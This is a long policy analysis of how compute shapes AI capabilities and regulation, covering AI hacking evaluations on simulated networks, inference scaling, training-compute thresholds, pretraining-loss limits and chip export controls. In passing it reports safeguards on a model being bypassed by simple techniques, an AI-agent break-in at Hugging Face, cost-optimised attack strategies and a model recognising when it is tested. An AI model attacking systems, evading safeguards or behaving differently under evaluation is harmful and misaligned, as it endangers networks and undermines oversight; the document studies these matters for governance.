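Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. In 2026 Anthropic limited the model's release and gave access through Project Glasswing to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly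 strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, would put the model slightly behind Mythos Preview, but either estimate gives defenders a head start of less than a year.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox in its public code before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of compute each. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files and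 steal passwords. Defenders who use AI to find more flaws will also publish more fixes for attackers to study, so they gain much less from a head start if updates remain slow.

A $1,000 attack is also far too small to appear in any chip registry or reach any training threshold. Faster updates would probably help more against such attacks than tighter control of compute.

Resilience also has limits. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Companies may have little reason to build defences that mostly benefit other people, so governments might have to pay for them. Some defences would also need uncomfortable powers, such as accessing sensitive networks without human approval or accessing private messages to detect manipulation.

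Large amounts of compute do give defenders one lasting advantage. Even if attackers have an equally good model, a company with far more chips can run many more copies of it, for instance to check more software. This is a reason for defenders to own compute, which is different from denying it to attackers.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare stronger measures, such as a moratorium on particular research, for capabilities that no defence could handle or models that nobody could control. The access effect makes such a moratorium harder to enforce each year. A government might monitor the handful of developers who can spend $100 million on a training run, but far more people can spend $460,000.

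## How much running compute changes what an AI system can do

Cheaper training weakens control over who can make a capable model, but anyone who has the model still needs chips to run it. How much those chips matter depends on how much a trained model gains from extra compute. Researchers can measure this by running the same model with different amounts of compute.

Some of the early evidence came from Hex, a two-player strategy board game. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs of different sizes and varied how much each one searched before it moved. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, while strong programs needed only about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, programs needed both, so more search no longer made up for less training.

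OpenAI's o1 showed a similar effect in language models in 2024. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose as it used more inference compute, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Forethought. According to Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models of similar size would have done with ten times the training compute.

### Changing only the budget

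*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent experiment, in which AISI ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five sets of problems, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its record of earlier work grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary. In half the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct.

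The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level testers normally use. The last column, calculated from the other figures, puts the gains on a common scale.

| Test | Kind of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
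| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The measured gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the larger budget was only 37% above the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Scores on HealthBench leveled off, and those on SWE-Bench Pro nearly did. The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

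Extra compute helps with software, but testers already allow a lot of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. METR's (2026) note on metrics suggests that a single score is good enough where extra compute hardly changes it. Where compute makes a large difference, a score means little unless the tester also reports how much the model could use.

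The failed attempts are more direct evidence of what limited the models. When the models could find out whether their answers were right, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench used up the whole budget, compared with about 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failures ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer until the scaffold stopped it. More tokens probably won't help a model stuck like this, though a different scaffold might.

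Whether the surrounding system tells a model if its answers are correct can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A programmer can get such feedback by running the code, but people rarely have an answer key for an expert question. Even the 9-point gain overstates the models' performance, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

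Dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, instead of using them in one long attempt, raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with separate attempts. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, which suggests that they are getting better at using a long one. Neither one long attempt nor several separate ones require a large connected cluster.

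The study provides less evidence about scaffolds. It used only one, which its designers deliberately kept simple, so they treat the gains as a minimum.

### Hacking tasks

Extra compute has some of its clearest effects in security tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking exercises. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

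With the limit at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of points, so each further gain costs more. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as many points as going from 1 million to 2 million, and takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the token budget for each attempt grows, because more attempts succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker with limited money would do best to stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, then start again.

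AISI later measured the gain as a "time horizon", the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened leading models' horizon on narrow hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. It also makes progress look slower, since the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

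These patterns may not hold for other kinds of work. AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. AISI also mentions results from METR that suggest gains at large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

To finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a model needed both a large token budget and enough ability to use it. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reports that with up to 100 million, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the end, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability.

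### The base model or the budget

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

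Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company, but the comparison between the models is still informative.

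The newer Astra model cut the price by about 60% compared with the older one. Sol failed the test, while the Astra models succeeded. This is strong evidence that the model matters, though Sol's failure at one budget doesn't prove that it would fail at every budget. AISI says that more money, a better scaffold or human guidance could improve results on the test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large gap between Sol and Astra on tests against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

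None of this isolates the effect of training compute, because newer models also benefit from better training methods. Ruiloba Portilla comes closer by comparing two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one, which took nine times as much compute to train, scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that smaller models gain most on easier tasks.

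On GPQA, a difficult science test, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match models trained with ten times as much, but they needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,000). This is a smaller increase than the 25-fold summary figure. The increase in compute would probably be smaller still, because smaller models usually do less computation per token.

When two models are close in capability, a modest amount of extra inference can reverse their ranking. Goemans and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Small leads are therefore less secure, but this isn't evidence that a weak model can catch up with a much better one just by running longer.

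A better model may also need far fewer tokens for a task that once required a large budget. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking exercises, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of these tasks would take a person 12 hours.

### Does cheap success make large compute less important?

$168, or about $11 an hour, is a trivial expense for someone who wants to attack one network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost only about $50. The attacker's main difficulty is getting a capable enough model without its safeguards. That may soon be easier, since Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027.

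The price will probably fall too, although nobody knows how fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if he averages differently and leaves out an outlier. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Even if prices fell only 9-fold, a $168 run would cost about $19 after a year. These results undercut any claim that people need large amounts of compute to do harm once a suitable model exists.

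Work on a large scale still takes a lot of compute. At $168 each, checking 100,000 company networks for weaknesses would cost $16.8 million. A defender would need more than 9,000 agents running at once to finish within a week, and would have to repeat some of the work whenever the networks changed. An attacker with that many targets would have similar costs.

Access to large amounts of compute also affects who reaches a new capability first. The $168 covers only the cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra, not what OpenAI spent to develop it.

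### How much inference the world can supply

People who want to run thousands of agents compete with everyone else for chips. At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of its AI computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that these chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of long sessions with coding agents, the estimate falls to about 500 million tokens a second.

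Long inputs have this effect partly because the chips must read stored information about all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Agents accumulate long histories as they work, so they strain the supply much more than ordinary chatbots do.

Epoch AI compares this supply with possible demand from software engineers. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta may, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily provide that for short requests. For the longest requests, they could meet the low estimate but would fall far short of the high one. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce today's tokens or how long the requests are.

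Supply is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth exceeds Epoch AI's May estimate of 3.4-fold but is less than half the roughly tenfold growth in demand. If both rates continued, demand would about double each year relative to supply, rather than triple as the May estimate implied. Any move to smaller models would slow the growth of demand relative to supply.

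A compute shortage would do little to stop a single harmful run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process around 5 billion tokens a second, almost 4 million times that rate. If a shortage tripled prices, the run would cost about $500. The shortage would be a much bigger problem for a hospital system or a small country that wanted to use agents every day.

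Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Other chips ran social media recommendation systems, open-weight models, image generators and the work of smaller developers.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at those rates, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. One of the companies would probably run into limits on money or chip production before then.

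Developers can also gain compute quickly by outbidding other users. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Customers who can't pay such prices may lose access even if no government restricts it. For large-scale use, prices may therefore limit access to compute more than the law does.

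### Which limit applies to which task

Compute is the main limit on long tasks where a machine can check the result and the model can already handle most of the steps. All ten models tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens in this test on work that would take an engineer weeks. At the price per token of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. A company could easily afford one such project but might struggle to pay for 10,000. Compute also limits much easier work, such as answering everyday questions, when it has to be done for an entire country.

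For other tasks, the limit is the model rather than compute, at least with current scaffolds. The remaining problems on SWE-Bench Pro seem to be mostly in this group, because models usually failed by repeating themselves with plenty of tokens left. Irregular's Elite challenges probably belong here too, as does Zero Energy for GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model can move a task out of this group, as Astra did. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

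For much important work, nobody knows what limits the gains from more running compute. Models stopped improving early on HealthBench, but McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the automatic grader failed to recognise better answers or the scaffold was unsuitable. When the researchers divided the budget among ten attempts, the share of conversations with at least one above-average answer rose from 50% to 78%, though this helps a patient only if somebody can pick out the good answer.

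Legal advice, business strategy and laboratory research have a similar problem, because good feedback comes late or not at all. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less with such work but treats the question as open. None of the seven tests covers the practical work of making a pathogen, so they can't show how much extra compute would help somebody attempt it. The models attacking AISI's simulated networks also didn't have to get past a human security team. Against a real team, a longer run would give an attacker more chances both to succeed and to get caught.

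## Whether training-compute thresholds still identify the most capable models

Laws on advanced AI place extra duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and mostly leave out the compute used to run models. Such a threshold is useful only if the models above it include the ones that most need checking. Critics doubted from the start that they would, and in December 2026 Anthropic gave them new evidence.

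### The thresholds in force

A training-compute threshold is like the turnover above which a shop must register for sales tax. A shop that crosses it has to file paperwork and may be inspected, but crossing it doesn't prove anything bad about the shop.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

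California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It gives officials no power to add a model that falls below this threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

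The United States had a federal threshold for just over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

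A developer would need about 43,000 H100 chips for three months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and about 4,300 to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, using Sastry and colleagues' assumptions for the H100.

### A cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that developers release far more models than any agency could examine, so regulators need a quick way to decide which ones deserve a closer look. They defend the FLOP count as this initial filter and don't claim that it measures danger.

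Training compute works well as a threshold because developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much computation a training run will take before the model exists. Nobody can test a model until after training. The compute figure also means the same thing at every company, and an auditor can check it against cloud bills. Small developers can easily tell that they are exempt. If 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs at least $100 million to rent, a university lab can be sure it falls below the threshold without legal advice.

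Heim and Koessler use training compute as a first filter to pick out models for testing. They think the safety measures a developer must take should depend on what those tests show the model can do, not on compute alone. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than catching a harmless one, because the tests will clear the harmless model, but the developer may never have to test the dangerous one.

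### What a FLOP count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, thought such misses were likely. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the next year, easily outperformed it with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

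The two models differ less in compute than in size because Meta trained the smaller Llama model on roughly four times as much text. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Still, a threshold between those figures would have covered Falcon but not the Llama model, which was more capable. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

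A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, with policy writers at Google DeepMind, explained why lowering the threshold every year or two to account for better training methods may not be enough. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it fairly reliably meant a better model. Developers have since found other ways to use compute, and an ordinary FLOP count measures some of them poorly.

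Training-compute thresholds count every operation equally, even though some improve a model more than others. OpenAI probably made its reasoning model o1 by training GPT-4o further in step-by-step reasoning, using less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 was allowed to think for longer. Epoch AI estimated that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Adding 10% to a model's FLOP count will rarely move it across a threshold, so a threshold can easily miss gains like these.

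Training-compute thresholds can miss capable models made by distillation, because regulators typically count only the compute used to train the small "student" and not that used to train the large "teacher" it imitates. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a developer could do that today with a teacher trained on 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the student would take 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The ratio may be much worse for today's larger models, but leading developers do use distillation.

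Developers also use models to write training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Neither counted the separate reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, when the model improves by trial and error.

Epoch AI's remaining objection is that tools, scaffolds and running time add capability after training, which no correction to the count of training FLOP can capture. Epoch AI still did not want to abandon thresholds, because it expected the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest spenders, which would make thresholds good enough for deciding whom to examine.

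### A growing list of models

A fixed threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast with 90% confidence that developers would train between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. For 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they expected between 45 and 148. They also expected the number of new models above these thresholds to rise each year.

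By 2028, the European rules could cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. That would waste some effort and might annoy many companies, but regulators could excuse most of the older models after a brief look. This is the opposite of Hooker's problem, but both can happen at once, with more and more ordinary models above the threshold while a few unusually efficient ones stay below it.

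Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The list would stay short, but developers usually keep their training compute secret, so a company might not know what the threshold was. A competitor's very large, inefficient training run could also raise the threshold above better models. If the largest run were Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, a more capable model trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be exempt.

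### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP set new performance records.

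Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, repeated the point on X, writing that people had typically overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. He clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10<sup>26</sup> by leaving out reinforcement learning, which California counts.

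The disclosure doesn't identify the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, notes that "most" means the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If he is right, California's threshold still covered Anthropic's best models in 2026 but missed some slightly weaker ones that had led the field when they were released. He also guesses that newer methods would allow an equally good model to be trained with about 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, the threshold will stop reliably covering even the best models.

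Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. That contradicts the expectation that the best models would come from the largest training runs. It fits better with Epoch AI's weaker claim about the biggest spenders, because Anthropic uses a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rents, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in roughly 13 days.

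The news also affects Kumar and Manning's forecast. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of Claude models, projections based on those estimates will probably count too many models above each threshold.

### Would 10<sup>25</sup> work better?

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which it described as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. He acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

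Cutting California's threshold tenfold, to 10<sup>25</sup>, would probably cover most of the Claude models it now doesn't cover, though "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> could in principle mean less than 10<sup>25</sup>. The cut would make up for only about 15 months of progress if the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or about two years if it falls threefold. Based on Kumar and Manning's ranges, the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models by the end of 2028. SB 53's revenue test would spare small companies the heaviest duties for these additional models.

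McCandlish cited the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as an example of what the present threshold misses. IT之家 reports this as his own claim, but he attributed it to a review by California. He probably meant the report that California's governor announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI keeps its training compute secret, so outsiders can't easily confirm which of the models involved were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

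Even with a lower threshold, the law might not have covered the break-in. As passed, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the events on its list involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, so stealing a company's data doesn't obviously qualify. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it a month after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

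The gap also undermines the law's purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. If important models and incidents fall outside the law, some of the most useful evidence will be missing.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Kaplan published his figures in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed a different measure two weeks earlier. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be voluntary, but legislators could use the same measure as a legal trigger.

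Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, testers look up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Loss falls whether a model improves through more chips or better methods, which is an advantage over counting FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a loss of 0.279 and the much newer Fable 5.2 had 0.237, so a threshold between the two would have covered Fable 5.2 however little compute it took.

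The weakness is that developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His evidence compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

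| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 probably also had the larger training run, in which case a FLOP threshold could have had the same result. The three Claude models had the same loss, but their scores rose by more than 10 points.

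Comparisons between the companies would be misleading because each measures loss on different text, which in OpenAI's case is its own code. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models only as the public can use them. This doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, since both are OpenAI models.

The relationship between loss and capability also seems to change over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scores on capability indexes have not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. A legislator who set a limit in 2025 would have misjudged how soon models would reach it.

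Kaplan adds that developers could make their models' loss look worse with almost no downside. For instance, they might change the settings used late in pre-training, then recover the lost performance with reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't mind, because they don't pay for a low loss. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers.

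His last concern is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Among four Claude models that Anthropic refined at about the same time, the larger ones behaved better in automated tests, with scores for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). But the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so this is weak evidence. California's FLOP count avoids the incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning because it includes that compute.

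### Other ways to decide who must comply

Legislators could base duties on what a model can do, who made it, or how much computation running it takes. The table shows how these triggers, and a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would apply to five invented cases if each law also covered models used only inside a company.

| Case | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training | Capability test | Developer's total spending | Large inference use |
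|---|---|---|---|---|
| A big company's leading model, trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches if many people use it |
| A start-up's strong model, distilled with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Misses | Catches if somebody tests it | Misses | Catches if many people use it |
| A biology model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Misses | Needs a specialised test | Misses | Misses |
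| Thousands of agents inside a big company, running the first model | Catches the model, ignores the number | Needs a test of the whole group | Catches | Catches |
| One person attacking a network with the start-up's model | Misses | Can only act before release | Misses | Misses |

A capability test comes closest to measuring what regulators want to know. It would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and it could identify a dangerous model from a small company. McCandlish wants rules to depend more on capabilities and on how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan would combine general capability scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies.

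A law that regulates only models found to be dangerous depends on someone testing them first, so it needs another rule to decide which developers must test. Heim and Koessler proposed compute thresholds for this purpose. Tests also come after training, so they can't give officials early notice. They miss any capabilities the testers fail to draw out, including what many copies of a model can do together.

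Rules for companies solve the problem of who should test. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and proposed a developer's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, moved partly in this direction. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill's full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending.

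Such a rule would easily cover Anthropic, whose efficient training runs hardly reduce its total research spending. It would also cover unreleased models and large groups of agents. Companies would find it harder to avoid than a limit on single training runs, though they might try to move research into separate firms. The rule would still miss a small company that distils a strong model, as well as anyone who downloads one, which is a serious weakness if open-weight models are only a few months behind. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

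Thresholds could also count inference compute, which evidence suggests adds capability, but this would be awkward to do. One method would convert extra inference compute into training compute. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and given 25 times the usual inference compute would count as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model. But the developer would have to predict how long its customers will run the model, and the developer of an open-weight model has no way to find out.

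The other method would put duties on whoever runs models at large scale. For example, a law could cover anyone who uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on inference in a year. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 50 trillion tokens, which would cost around $115 million at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy. The rule would cover a company running a very large number of research agents and every popular translation service, but the attack used less than two millionths of the limit.

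An inference threshold low enough to catch a run that small would also cover millions of ordinary users. The same applies to the one-person attack in the last row of the table. To prevent that attack, the law has to apply before someone publishes the model, and only the capability test offers much chance of preventing it at that stage.

California may soon use several of these triggers together. The November report recommends state safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to limit AI systems that design their successors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The disclosure rule would count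 compute that no current threshold includes, and would cover the research that Kaplan thinks may keep developers at the frontier without larger training runs. None of this is law yet, and legislators can't introduce bills until 7 December.

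## Whether states can withhold compute across borders

California can require a developer in San Francisco to test its models, but not a developer in Beijing. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI development by withholding chips instead. Officials first controlled where chips go, then considered who owns the company that receives them, and since November 2026 have also considered who rents time on them.

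### From shipments to ownership

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for anyone supplying the most advanced GPUs to China. A foreign direct product rule extended this to advanced GPUs made abroad. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* explains that the rule covered all of them because every chip factory uses some American equipment. The same package restricted sales of chipmaking machines and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

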